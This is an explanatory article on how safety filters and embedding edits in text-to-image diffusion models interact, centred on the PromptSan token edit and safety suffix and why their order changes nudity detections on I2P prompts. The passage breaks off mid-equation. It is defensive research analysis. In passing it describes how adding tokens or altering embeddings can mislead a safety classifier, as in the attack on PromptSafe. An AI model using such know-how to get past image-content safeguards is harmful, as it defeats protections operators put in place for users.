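# The Order of Safety Filters and Embedding Edits in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

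## How a text-to-image system works and where safeguards act

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a number of steps. The prompt steers each step until an image remains. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures from the web, which include pornography and violence, so the models can draw both. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* states that the training data for Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model, contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without additional safety mechanisms.

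A safeguard is any part of a text-to-image system meant to keep unwanted content out of the images. Systems often apply several to one request. A classifier may check the prompt, another component may alter the prompt's numerical form, and a second classifier may check the finished image. Each safeguard acts on what the earlier ones leave, so the order in which they act, called the application order, can change the result even when the safeguards themselves stay the same. Whether it does depends on what passes from one stage of the system to the next.

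### One prompt, from words to image

Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It has a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder, whose decoder produces the final image. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* runs version 1.4 on the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter".

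A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,408, and pads or truncates the sequence to 77 tokens. A lookup table converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second vector marking the token's position is added to it. The text encoder turns these sums into 77 new vectors of the same size, which form the prompt embedding. The denoising network receives the request only in this form. In this encoder, each position also draws on the positions before it, so the vector for "otter" can include some of the meaning of an earlier word such as "watercolor". Changing the vector of one harmful word therefore does not necessarily remove its meaning from the vectors that follow.

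The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Other generators use T5, a model that learned from text alone. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, call both somewhat outdated. They trained 27 image models with 12 different encoders and scored how well the images matched difficult prompts. When they used each encoder's last layer as the embedding, a version of CLIP scored 0.622 and a much larger T5 scored 0.741. Large language models did better than T5 only when the researchers averaged the vectors from all of the models' layers.

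Denoising works on a compressed representation of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. The autoencoder, trained beforehand, can compress a 512 × 512 colour image into a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, which is 48 times smaller. Generation starts with a latent of pure noise. At each of the 30 steps in the notebook, the network predicts the noise in the latent and a scheduler removes some of it. The prompt embedding enters the network through cross-attention, which compares each region of the latent with the embedding's 77 vectors and adds a weighted mixture of them. Every step uses the same embedding, so a single edit to it before denoising affects all 30.

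The prompt alone would steer rather weakly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. At each step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt embedding c and one with the embedding of an empty prompt ∅, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃(z, c) = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the current latent, ε is the network's noise prediction and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. The notebook uses s = 7.5. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as (1 + w) times the prediction with the prompt minus w times the one without, so s = 1 + w. Unlike an earlier technique, which needed a separate classifier trained on noisy images, classifier-free guidance needs only a network trained both with and without prompts. The developers of Stable Diffusion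 1.4 dropped the text 10% of the time during training. Stronger guidance brings samples closer to the prompt but makes them less diverse, according to the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026).

Guidance also magnifies the effect of embedding edits. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At a guidance scale of s = 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. If an edit to the embedding lowers the 0.30 by 0.02, to 0.28, the guided prediction falls by 0.15, to 0.80.

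After the last step the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

### Where safeguards act

Safeguards differ in what they do to a request as well as in where they act. *InGuard* (2026), which describes a safety system from the Chinese company Alibaba, divides them into detection methods, which identify risk, and enhancement methods, which suppress unsafe content so that the user still gets a picture. Detection methods block or pass a request without changing it, while enhancement methods alter the text, the embedding, the weights or the latent and let generation continue.

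Safeguards can first act on the prompt. A text classifier can refuse it, or a language model can rewrite it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls these safeguards "external" because they act before the prompt enters the model, and calls those that modify the model's parameters or features "internal".

Both filters and edits can also act on the prompt embedding. A classifier can read the vectors directly, as in *InGuard*, which avoids running a separate language model. An embedding edit can move the vectors away from a harmful meaning, and a safety suffix, a learned sequence of vectors added after the prompt, can suppress harmful content. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents both an embedding edit and a safety suffix under the name PromptSan.

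Concept erasure changes the generator's weights before any request arrives. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the common method, in which developers retrain the network until its noise prediction for an unwanted concept, such as "Van Gogh", matches the original network's prediction for a harmless substitute, such as "artist". Other methods compute the new weights without repeated training. Either way, the change applies to every later request, so a safeguard added afterwards may have been tuned for a generator that behaved differently.

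During denoising, a safeguard can steer. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a third noise prediction, conditioned on a written list of unwanted things such as violence, nudity and blood. They then subtract a safety term γ inside the guidance formula:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ]

The term γ points toward the unwanted concepts, so subtracting it pushes the image away from them. It is active only for the numbers in the latent where the prompt would pull the image toward those concepts, so its size depends on the prompt embedding. A deciding safeguard can also work at this stage. The one in *InGuard* estimates the final clean latent partway through generation and stops the process if the estimate appears unsafe.

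The last place a safeguard can act is on the finished image, and Stable Diffusion comes with a checker for this. The Hugging Face user natolambert, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, explains that the checker compares the image with a fixed list of concepts in CLIP's embedding space, and that its makers keep the list hidden to hinder reverse engineering. Schramowski (2023), in the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, considered the checker suitable for warning users but rejected it for measurement because of its high rate of false alarms. Operators can also leave the checker out. Schramowski and colleagues found that the website lexica.art generated images that the checker would have withheld.

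### When the order can matter

If two safeguards only decide whether to allow a prompt, as two text classifiers with different training do, their order doesn't affect the verdict, because the system draws the picture only if both let the prompt through. The order may affect the amount of computation, since running the classifier that needs less computation first saves some runs of the other. The same reasoning covers a text classifier and an image checker, although these two can't actually be swapped, because the image doesn't exist until denoising is over.

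When a system uses both a text classifier and an embedding edit, their order can change whether a prompt is blocked. Suppose the classifier gives each prompt a harm score between 0 and 1 and blocks at 0.50 or above. Suppose also that, without safeguards, the score equals the amount of unwanted content in the image. The edit lowers the score by 0.30 but the unwanted content by only 0.10. The results for three prompts are as follows.

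| Harm score of the prompt | Classifier first, then edit | Edit first, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | image with 0.30 unwanted content | image with 0.30 unwanted content |
| 0.70 | blocked | image with 0.60 unwanted content |
| 0.90 | blocked | blocked |

Only the middle prompt comes out differently. The order matters here for prompts that score at least 0.50 and less than 0.80, because the edit moves them across the threshold. How much it matters for a whole system depends on how many real prompts score in that range, which nobody can determine from the design of the two parts.

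In the toy case, editing first would be better if the edit lowered the unwanted content by the full 0.30. The middle prompt would then yield an image with 0.40, below the classifier's threshold, and the user would get an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. The example therefore does not show that the classifier should come first. An edit can also mistakenly raise a harmless prompt from 0.45 to 0.55, and editing first then causes a needless block.

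In some systems, the classifier only determines whether a later safeguard runs and does not block prompts itself. If an early edit lowers the middle prompt's score to 0.40, a stronger safeguard that depends on the classifier never runs, and the prompt proceeds with only the weak edit.

Two edits can interfere even without a classifier. If both subtract fixed amounts, their order does not matter. But if one subtracts 0.30 and the other halves its input, a value of 0.70 becomes 0.20 if the subtraction comes first and 0.05 if the halving does. Safety guidance resembles the halving because the size of its adjustment depends on the embedding it receives.

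Whether one safeguard changes what another reads or writes matters more than which runs first. For example, a system could run the embedding edit first and still give the classifier an unedited copy of the prompt. The classifier would then return the same result as if it had run before the edit.

### The measures and the models

Most experiments on nudity use I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which Schramowski and colleagues published along with their guidance method. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote, in seven categories such as sexual content and violence. Some of the prompts mention nothing improper but still lead Stable Diffusion to generate improper images, which makes them hard for a text classifier to catch.

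Researchers run NudeNet, an open-source detector of nudity and body parts, on the generated images. The totals depend on which detections a team counts. Xie and colleagues count every detection with a confidence of at least 0.6 in eight categories, including armpits, bellies and feet, so one image can add several to the total. Schramowski and colleagues count only exposed genitalia.

Two further measures show whether a safeguard affects harmless requests. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and spread of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images. Lower values mean the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. The CLIP score measures how similar CLIP's vector for an image is to its vector for the prompt, and higher is better. Xie and colleagues compute both on 30,000 captions of everyday photographs.

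The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, written to evade the safeguards, that still produce the unwanted content. *SteerDiff* (2024) reports a rate of 25.36% for its own defence, meaning about one attack in four succeeded.

Much of the evidence on order comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Later experiments include newer models such as FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Z-Image. *Z-Image* (2025) gives 32 billion parameters for FLUX.2, 20 billion for Qwen-Image and 6 billion for Z-Image. Qwen-Image keeps the same overall design of an encoder, an autoencoder and a denoising network, but its encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also processes images (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen-Image-2.0 uses that encoder's successor, Qwen3-VL (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). A classifier or an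 edit fitted to CLIP's vectors will not work on these encoders' embeddings without new training.

Z-Image differs in two other ways that matter for the order of safeguards. Its fast version, Z-Image-Turbo, calls the denoising network only eight times per image, so guidance can act at fewer steps. It also relies on a prompt enhancer, which expands the user's text before encoding. A text classifier placed before the enhancer therefore reads a different prompt from one placed after it.

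The newer models also produce less unwanted content from the old test prompts. In *InGuard*, an AI annotator flagged as pornographic between 3.21% (for a FLUX.2 model) and 16.49% (for Z-Image-Turbo) of the images generated from I2P prompts. With prompts the team derived from real photographs, the range was 30.50% to 76.92%. An experiment that runs I2P on a current model therefore starts with little unwanted content to remove, so a difference between two orders would be harder to detect than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

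## Editing harmful tokens and adding a safety suffix: the two PromptSan methods

Xie and colleagues ran two PromptSan safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in both orders. Both change what the generator receives from the prompt without changing the model's weights. PromptSan-Modify edits the vectors of a few harmful tokens, while PromptSan-Suffix adds 20 learned vectors to the prompt.

Both methods use a small text classifier, with about 1.1 million parameters, that takes 768 numbers from CLIP and returns the probability that the content is harmful. The team trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm, such as nudity or violence, on the VISU dataset. Both methods also use the classifier as a gate, passing any prompt that scores below a threshold γ to the image generator unchanged.

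### Moving the harmful tokens

Once the classifier has flagged a prompt, PromptSan-Modify has to find the tokens responsible. Let C be the classifier's score for the whole prompt and eᵢ the vector of token i. The method uses the loss

L = −log(1 − C)

which is close to zero for a prompt that scores as harmless and grows without limit as C approaches 1. The gradient of L with respect to eᵢ is a list of 768 numbers, one for each number in the vector, and each tells how fast the loss would change if that number changed. The largest of them, ignoring the sign, is the token's sensitivity:

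gᵢ = ‖∇L(eᵢ)‖∞

The method keeps the most sensitive tokens, in a proportion set by a parameter p, and a mask sets the gradients of all the others to zero. It then moves each remaining vector against its gradient, with a step size η:

eⱼ ← eⱼ − η · ∇L(eⱼ)

In a hypothetical example, the prompt "a bloody room" has a score of 0.80, the threshold is 0.50, and each word's vector has two numbers instead of 768. The gradients are (0.08, 0.00) for "a", (1.60, −0.80) for "bloody" and (0.24, 0.16) for "room". The sensitivities are then 0.08, 1.60 and 0.24, and the mask keeps only "bloody", so the other two vectors don't change. With η = 0.3, the vector for "bloody" moves from (1.00, 0.50) to (0.52, 0.74). If the classifier applies the usual logistic function to a weighted sum of all the numbers in the vectors, the score falls to 0.55. A second step lowers it to 0.35, and the prompt passes.

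The procedure differs slightly from the equation. Xie and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradients so that each number moves by about the learning rate at every step. With ten steps at a rate of 0.03, a number in a chosen vector can move by roughly 0.3. The stopping rule is also unclear. The written description mentions both a fixed number of steps and a score below γ, but the listed algorithm runs all the steps without checking the score.

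Changing only a few vectors has a weakness, because the text encoder spreads meaning along the sequence. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) blanked out individual vectors in CLIP's output and found that removing one word's vector did not change the overall content of the generated image. Even the padding after the prompt carries some of its meaning. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, argue that a generator can therefore rebuild an unwanted concept from what remains in unrelated tokens. Xie and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a partly edited prompt can pass the text classifier and still yield a harmful image. They give this as one reason for developing the suffix and speed as the other, since PromptSan-Modify must compute gradients for every flagged request.

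### Learning a safety suffix

PromptSan-Suffix does its optimisation in advance. The suffix S consists of 20 vectors of 768 numbers each. The team took the length from attacks on language models, in which a short string added to a request makes the model comply with it. PromptSan reverses the purpose. For harmful prompts T, training aims to satisfy two conditions on average:

C_text(E([T; S])) ≤ γ_text

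C_image(G(E([T; S]))) ≤ γ_image

Here E is the text encoder, G is the image generator, and [T; S] is the prompt followed by the suffix. C_image is a classifier that scores the generated images during training.

The suffix starts as 20 random vectors, and the text-to-image model stays fixed during training. In each of 15 rounds, the system attaches the suffix to a batch of harmful prompts and generates images. It computes how strongly the image classifier's loss depends on each vector and selects the k most influential (k = 10 in the main experiment). It then adjusts the selected vectors to lower the text classifier's loss, in 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

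The image classifier determines which vectors change, and the text classifier determines the direction they move. No step directly adjusts the suffix to make the images safer, so the method assumes that a lower text score comes with a safer image, at least for vectors that strongly affect the image.

When a request arrives, the text classifier identifies the category of harm in the original prompt, and the system attaches the suffix for that category. Neither step needs gradients.

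A suffix trained in this way also lowers the classifier's score for the prompt. Suppose the classifier adds up the evidence of harm and converts the sum into a probability. A prompt with a sum of 2.2 scores 0.90. If the suffix contributes −4.0, the sum falls to −1.8 and the score to 0.14, although every word the user wrote is still there. A low score is normally evidence that the prompt is harmless, but once the suffix is added, it may only mean that the suffix was trained to lower the score. The image may well be safe too, but the score is no longer an independent check of its safety.

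Xie and colleagues have some direct evidence of this effect. They ran harmful prompts from eight VISU categories through a classifier, first with a trained suffix and then with a suffix of empty strings to keep the lengths equal, and extracted the features from its second-to-last layer. They plotted the features in two dimensions using t-SNE, a technique designed to keep similar points close together, and the two groups lie largely apart. The plot shows that the suffix changes what the classifier computes, but not how many verdicts changed from harmful to harmless.

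### Results on nudity

NudeNet made 659 detections in the images that unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the I2P prompts. PromptSan-Modify reduced the total to 43 (93%) and PromptSan-Suffix to 38 (94%). Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 289 to 19 with PromptSan-Modify and to 9 with PromptSan-Suffix. Detections of exposed genitalia fell from 22 to 2 with PromptSan-Modify and to 0 with PromptSan-Suffix.

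The comparison covered four concept erasure methods (concept ablation, ESD-u, UCE and MACE) and the guidance method Safe Latent Diffusion. Both PromptSan methods had fewer total detections than all five. However, MACE left only one detection of male breasts while each PromptSan method left four, contrary to the paper's claim that the PromptSan methods did best in every category.

Two other teams tested the same baselines with I2P prompts and the same detection threshold, but the totals differ widely. *MACE* (2024), which introduced the erasure method of that name, is also the source of the test protocol.

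| Safeguard | Xie and colleagues | *MACE* | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 659 | 743 | 751 |
| Concept ablation | 98 | 838 | 215 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 369 | 212 | 149 |
| ESD-u | 79 | 123 | 55 |
| UCE | 371 | 182 | 165 |
| MACE | 77 | 111 | 123 |
| PromptSan-Modify | 43 | | |
| PromptSan-Suffix | 38 | | |

UCE left twice as many detections in Xie and colleagues' experiment as in either of the other two, and the counts for concept ablation range from 98 to more than the unprotected model's. Because results for the same method vary this much between experiments, the difference of five detections between PromptSan-Modify and PromptSan-Suffix is no reason to prefer one to the other. Xiong and colleagues have since got below 38 on this benchmark, down to a single detection, by editing the whole embedding, checking the image and editing again where necessary.

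The team also varied how many vectors each method changes. For PromptSan-Modify, the parameter p gave these totals:

| p | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 43 | 70 | 92 | 71 |

Changing fewer tokens worked best. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because most harmful prompts contain only a few problematic words. Moving many vectors at once may also lower the score below the threshold before the harmful word's vector has moved far, but this would require the procedure to stop early. Neither explanation accounts for the improvement between p = 0.5 and p = 1.

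For PromptSan-Suffix, the number of vectors updated in each round mattered even more:

| k | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 136 | 99 | 38 | 81 |

The team attributes the result at k = 10 to better generalisation across prompts. However, each value of k requires a newly trained suffix, and with only one total per value, the effect of k is hard to separate from random variation between training runs. The team also reports no total for an untrained suffix of 20 random vectors, which might remove some nudity just by disrupting the image.

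The headline totals of 43 and 38 are the best of these two series, and Xie and colleagues chose the settings on the same benchmark they used for the comparison, so the totals probably make PromptSan look somewhat better than it is. They also cover only nudity. For blood, ghosts, violence and shocking content, the team presents example images and reports that PromptSan works less well on violence.

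### Effects on harmless images

On harmless captions, PromptSan had an FID of 15.16 and a CLIP score of 30.70. The label for this result, "Ours", does not specify which of the two methods produced it. Among the five baselines, FID ranged from 13.42 for MACE to 20.92 for Safe Latent Diffusion, and CLIP scores ranged from 29.41 for MACE to 31.29 for UCE. PromptSan therefore ranks in the middle on both measures.

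The comparison doesn't include the unprotected model. *MACE* reports an FID of 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.34 for that model, so PromptSan may raise FID by about 1.1 points and lower CLIP score by about 0.6. This is a rough estimate at best, because the two papers' FID values for UCE (14.07 and 16.09) differ by more than that.

It is also unclear whether the gate was active in this test. If it was, and the classifier flagged few of the captions, nearly all the images should be identical to the unprotected model's. We could then learn little from the scores about how the edit or the suffix affects a harmless prompt that the classifier flags by mistake. Xie and colleagues do deliberately attach the suffix to some harmless prompts, and their example images keep the requested content.

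### Before or after the text encoder

The paper contains two incompatible accounts of where the suffix joins the prompt. In the training equations, the encoder processes [T; S], so the suffix enters the encoder with the prompt's tokens. In the description of inference, the system attaches the suffix to the prompt "features", and the algorithms for combining the two methods use [E(T); S], which places the suffix after the encoder. Vector size doesn't show which account is correct, because this encoder's input and output vectors both contain 768 numbers.

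If the suffix is added before the encoder, the encoder processes it together with the prompt. Each position draws only on earlier ones, so the suffix cannot change the vectors of the user's words. It can change the end marker and the padding after it, and its own 20 vectors take on some of the prompt's meaning. The change to the end marker matters because Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, found that a single end-marker vector was enough to generate images similar to those from the full prompt.

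Adding the suffix early also leaves less room for the user's prompt. The encoder has 77 positions, of which the start and end markers take two and the suffix takes 20, leaving 55. Unless the system reserves room for the suffix, a longer prompt could push it past the limit, and truncation would remove it.

If the suffix goes in after the encoder, it is the same 20 vectors for every prompt in a category, and the prompt's own 77 vectors don't change. The suffix can still influence the image through cross-attention. The attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on the suffix reduces the weight on the prompt.

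Where the suffix is attached also determines whether it can affect the classifier's score. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) builds a classifier for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that uses only the end marker's vector, because that vector gathers information from the whole prompt. PromptSan's classifier likewise takes a single vector of 768 numbers. If that vector is the end marker's, a suffix attached after the encoder would have no effect on the score. PromptSan-Modify would then also have to change the tokens before encoding, since the other output vectors would have a gradient of zero. If the classifier instead averages all the output vectors, both methods could work after the encoder.

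Related systems have worked with either position. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds its learned vectors before the encoder and attaches them to every prompt, with no gate. This cut the share of unsafe images from 39.21% to 5.84% across four categories. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places a learned vector in front of the encoder's output and scales it by a toxicity score. In its tests, the share fell from 38.19% to 2.36%. We therefore can't tell from PromptSan's good results which position it uses.

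Xie and colleagues also trained a prefix with the same settings as the suffix. It left 45 detections, compared with 38 for the suffix, and they conclude that the position makes no significant difference. If the vectors are attached after the encoder, a prefix and a suffix would be interchangeable, because cross-attention ignores the order of the vectors. If they are attached before the encoder, a prefix could influence every word of the prompt, while a suffix could influence none of them. The similar totals therefore fit attachment after the encoder slightly better, although a prefix and a suffix attached before it could also happen to work equally well in different ways.

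### When the edit takes effect

PromptSan can also start partway through denoising, using the original prompt embedding until then. Xie and colleagues tested this with 100 denoising steps, counted down from 100. Starting at step 100, the very beginning, removed the nudity but lost some fine texture and colour. Starting at step 60 or later gave PromptSan too little influence to remove the nudity fully. They chose step 80 as a compromise, so the harmful embedding guides the first 20 steps.

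This pattern agrees with earlier work. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end-marker vectors of two prompts at different points in a 50-step process and found that the prompt acts mainly in the early steps, which fix the overall shape, while the later steps fill in detail. An edit that begins late therefore comes after the shape of the body is set.

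The paper supports starting at step 80 with a figure of example images, but it doesn't give detection totals for the three starting points. The main experiment also used 50 steps instead of 100, and the paper doesn't specify how the starting point was converted. If the proportion stayed the same, the edit began after the first ten steps. The totals of 43 and 38 may therefore come from safeguards that were inactive for the first fifth of denoising.

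## The same two safeguards in both orders

Xie and colleagues combined PromptSan-Modify and PromptSan-Suffix in both orders to find out whether the methods work together. Modify-then-Suffix edits the harmful vectors before adding the suffix, and Suffix-then-Modify does the reverse. With the same model and prompts, NudeNet made 47 detections for Modify-then-Suffix and 201 for Suffix-then-Modify.

### One flagged prompt on two routes

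In this hypothetical example, the prompt is "a nude figure on a beach" and the threshold is γ = 0.50. As in the earlier suffix example, the evidence of harm adds up to 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90 without the suffix, and the suffix contributes −4.0 to the sum.

Modify-then-Suffix handles the prompt as follows:

1. The text encoder produces the prompt embedding E(T), and the classifier scores it. The score of 0.90 is above the threshold, so the edit runs.
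2. PromptSan-Modify changes the most sensitive vectors in E(T). Suppose it moves the vector for "nude" far enough to bring the sum down to −0.4 and the score to 0.40.
3. The system appends the suffix S, which gives the longer embedding [E(T); S].
4. The generator draws the image from this longer embedding, which contains an edited prompt and an intact suffix.

The classifier finishes its work before the suffix arrives, so the suffix cannot affect its verdict.

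Suffix-then-Modify starts from the same E(T):

1. The system appends the suffix to the unedited embedding.
2. The classifier scores the longer embedding. The sum is now 2.2 − 4.0 = −1.8 and the score is 0.14, so the edit does not run.
3. The generator draws the image.

A more explicit prompt can still trigger the edit. If its sum is 5.0, the suffix lowers the sum to 1.0, which gives a score of 0.73. PromptSan-Modify then runs on the longer embedding and can change any of its vectors, including the 20 in the suffix.

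As published, the last step of this second algorithm passes E(T), the embedding without the suffix, to the generator, although the preceding steps build and edit the longer version. The listing for Modify-then-Suffix passes the longer version, as expected. The discrepancy may be a misprint, but it matters for interpreting the result.

So the two procedures differ in what the classifier scores, in which vectors the edit can change and, if the listing is accurate, in what the generator receives. Without these differences the order would have no effect. If a system attached the suffix first, scored and edited only the prompt's own vectors, and then generated from the prompt and suffix together, the generator would receive the same numbers as in Modify-then-Suffix.

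Both listings also attach the suffix to every prompt. PromptSan-Suffix on its own attaches it only to flagged prompts, after classifying the original prompt by category of harm. A system with several suffixes would need that classification anyway to choose one. It could also use the result to decide whether to make the edit, so the suffix could not influence that decision.

### The totals

The counts below come from images generated with the I2P prompts.

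| Safeguards | Detections | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 659 | |
| PromptSan-Suffix | 38 | 94.2% |
| PromptSan-Modify | 43 | 93.5% |
| Modify-then-Suffix | 47 | 92.9% |
| Suffix-then-Modify | 201 | 69.5% |

Suffix-then-Modify left more than four times as many detections as Modify-then-Suffix. It did worse in seven of the eight body-part categories and equally well in the eighth. It still removed over two thirds of the detections.

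Neither order did better than the suffix alone, or even the edit alone. This is surprising for Modify-then-Suffix, where both safeguards act in full. PromptSan-Modify leaves about 6.5% of the detections, so if the two methods failed independently, it would leave two or three of the 38 that get past the suffix. The actual count of 47 suggests that they fail on many of the same prompts, or that the edit makes the suffix less effective.

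The second possibility is plausible because Xie and colleagues trained the suffix on ordinary harmful prompts, so an edited embedding may be unlike anything in its training data. However, the difference between 47 and 38 is too small to show this. If the detections were independent, the difference between two such counts would have a standard deviation of about nine from chance alone. Modify-then-Suffix removes the nudity from some example images and leaves it in others, which the team says needs further study.

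The results for the single methods also limit how many detections could come from harmful prompts that the gate misses. Neither method changes a prompt that the classifier passes, so any nudity in the resulting image must appear in both totals. Since PromptSan-Suffix left only 38 detections, missed prompts can account for at most 38 of the original 659. The prompts behind the other 621 must have scored above the threshold before the suffix could change their scores. Missed prompts therefore cannot explain the 201 detections, so something must have gone wrong after the system added the suffix.

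### The explanation that Xie and colleagues offer

Xie and colleagues tentatively give two reasons for the poor result of Suffix-then-Modify. One is that the suffix affects harmful content more strongly than the edit does. The other is that the suffix can make the text classifier misinterpret the original prompt, which undermines the edit that follows.

The relative strength of the methods doesn't explain much of the difference between the two orders. Both combinations include the suffix, so a strong suffix should help in either order. The evidence that the suffix is stronger is also weak, since the two methods differ by only five detections when used alone.

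Misinterpretation depends on the order, because the classifier receives the suffix only in Suffix-then-Modify. It is also a likely side effect of the training, which adjusts the suffix to lower this kind of classifier's score. Qi and colleagues' work on the CLIP text encoder shows how a suffix could have this effect. They found that the end marker spreads its attention evenly over the tokens in early layers and concentrates on the meaningful ones only in later layers. If a ten-token prompt enters the encoder with a 20-vector suffix, the start and end markers bring the total to 32 positions, so even attention would give the suffix 20/32, or about 63%, of the weight in those early layers.

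Qi and colleagues also measured how far adversarial prompts lie from harmless ones in the space of end-marker vectors. Prompts with symbols injected to produce harmful images were the furthest of the kinds they tested. These attacks have the opposite purpose to a safety suffix, but they show that adding a few tokens can greatly change the vector a classifier may rely on.

However, this mechanism requires the suffix to enter the encoder with the prompt, and both listings add it after encoding. The explanation can therefore be right only if the suffix does go through the encoder, contrary to the listings, or if the classifier also uses the suffix's own vectors.

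"Misinterpret" can also mean two things. The classifier may score a harmful prompt below the threshold, so the edit never runs. Or it may flag the prompt but respond most strongly to the wrong vectors, so the edit runs but changes the wrong ones. The paper does not specify which happened, and the two cases lead to different predictions.

### Why a skipped edit is not enough

The paper does not separately test the explanation, but its totals can be used to check it. The check below is an inference from those totals, not a finding by Xie and colleagues.

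Suppose first that the suffix lowers every harmful prompt's score below the threshold, the edit never runs, and the suffix stays in place. The generator then receives the original prompt followed by the suffix, as it does when PromptSan-Suffix works alone. Xie and colleagues took the random seed and guidance scale for each prompt from the I2P dataset and used 50 denoising steps throughout. The same input with the same seed should give the same image, so the total should be close to 38.

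The count need not be exactly 38. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library of diffusion models, warns that a seed does not guarantee identical results on different hardware, particularly on graphics processors. Small numerical differences might change a few detections, but they are very unlikely to add 163.

Suppose the edit does run on some prompts but changes only the prompt's own vectors. The generator then receives an edited prompt and an intact suffix, much as in Modify-then-Suffix, which left 47 detections. The two cases would match only approximately, because the edit might change a somewhat different set of vectors when the suffix is present.

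A mixture of these two cases would not produce a total of 201 either. Each prompt would yield roughly the same image as it did under either PromptSan-Suffix or Modify-then-Suffix. Even if every prompt got the worse of its two images, the total could not exceed 38 + 47 = 85. So for at least some prompts, the generator probably received an altered suffix or none at all.

PromptSafe scales its learned vector by a toxicity score that comes from the prompt alone. The vector therefore cannot affect the score, but a wrong score weakens the protection. Jing and colleagues attacked the toxicity classifier by altering the text embedding it receives. Its accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%, and its average score for them fell from 0.99 to 0.59. The share of unsafe images rose from 6.25% to 11.00%.

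So the unsafe share less than doubled even though the errors weakened PromptSafe's only safeguard. In Suffix-then-Modify, a wrong verdict should do less harm, since it cancels the edit and leaves the suffix at full strength. Yet the total was more than five times the total with the suffix alone. The comparison is loose because the two experiments use different measures and different kinds of interference, but it also suggests that a wrong verdict is only part of the problem.

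### An altered suffix or a missing one

The remaining possibilities can be set out by what the generator receives.

| What happens in Suffix-then-Modify | What the generator receives | Expected detections |
|---|---|---|
| The edit does not run | Original prompt, intact suffix | About 38 |
| The edit changes only prompt vectors | Edited prompt, intact suffix | About 47 |
| The edit changes suffix vectors | Prompt, altered suffix | Unknown |
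| The system drops the suffix but keeps the edit | Edited prompt if flagged, otherwise the original | Between about 43 and 659 |
| The system drops both, as in the listing | Original prompt | About 659 |

The actual total of 201 excludes the last row. If the program followed the listing exactly, it would discard the suffix and any edit made to the longer embedding, and the images would be the same as without safeguards. Either the final step is a misprint or the program differed from the listing in some other way. Two possibilities remain, that the suffix was altered or that the system dropped it but kept the edit.

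The edit could easily alter the suffix. PromptSan-Modify selects the most sensitive 10% of the vectors, which is about eight of the 77 in the prompt embedding. Adding the suffix raises the total to 97 and the selection to about ten. Several of these may well come from the suffix, since its training favoured vectors that influence the result. Each suffix vector selected also takes a place that might have gone to a harmful word.

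The edit can change a number in a selected vector by about 0.3. A full round of suffix training can change it by only about 0.1, so a single edit can shift part of the suffix as far as three rounds of training could.

It is less obvious that such changes would make the images worse, since suffix training also lowers the text classifier's score. But suffix training uses an image classifier to choose which vectors to update, and the edit does not, so the edit could lower the text score while making the image worse. The suffix trained by updating all 20 vectors, without that choice, left 81 detections instead of 38, which gives this some support.

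Still, even the worst of the trained suffixes left 136 detections, well below 201. To explain the result, the edit would have to damage the suffix more than any of the poorer training settings did. It would also have to run often. Suppose an altered suffix gives no protection at all, and an intact one does as well as PromptSan-Suffix alone. Let x be the share of the original detections that come from prompts on which the edit ran, and assume that what remains is spread evenly. Then

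(1 − x) · 38 + x · 659 = 201

and x is about 0.26. If an altered suffix still gives some protection, x must be larger. Prompts responsible for at least a quarter of the nudity would thus have remained above the threshold with the suffix attached. The extra detections would come from these prompts, on which the classifier gave the correct verdict.

A missing suffix leads to the opposite conclusion. In this case, the system uses the suffix while scoring and editing but removes it before generation, for instance by cutting the embedding back to its original 77 vectors. Flagged prompts get the edit, while prompts that the suffix has brought below the threshold get no protection. Let y be the share of the original detections that come from these unprotected prompts. If the edit works as well as it does alone, then

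(1 − y) · 43 + y · 659 = 201

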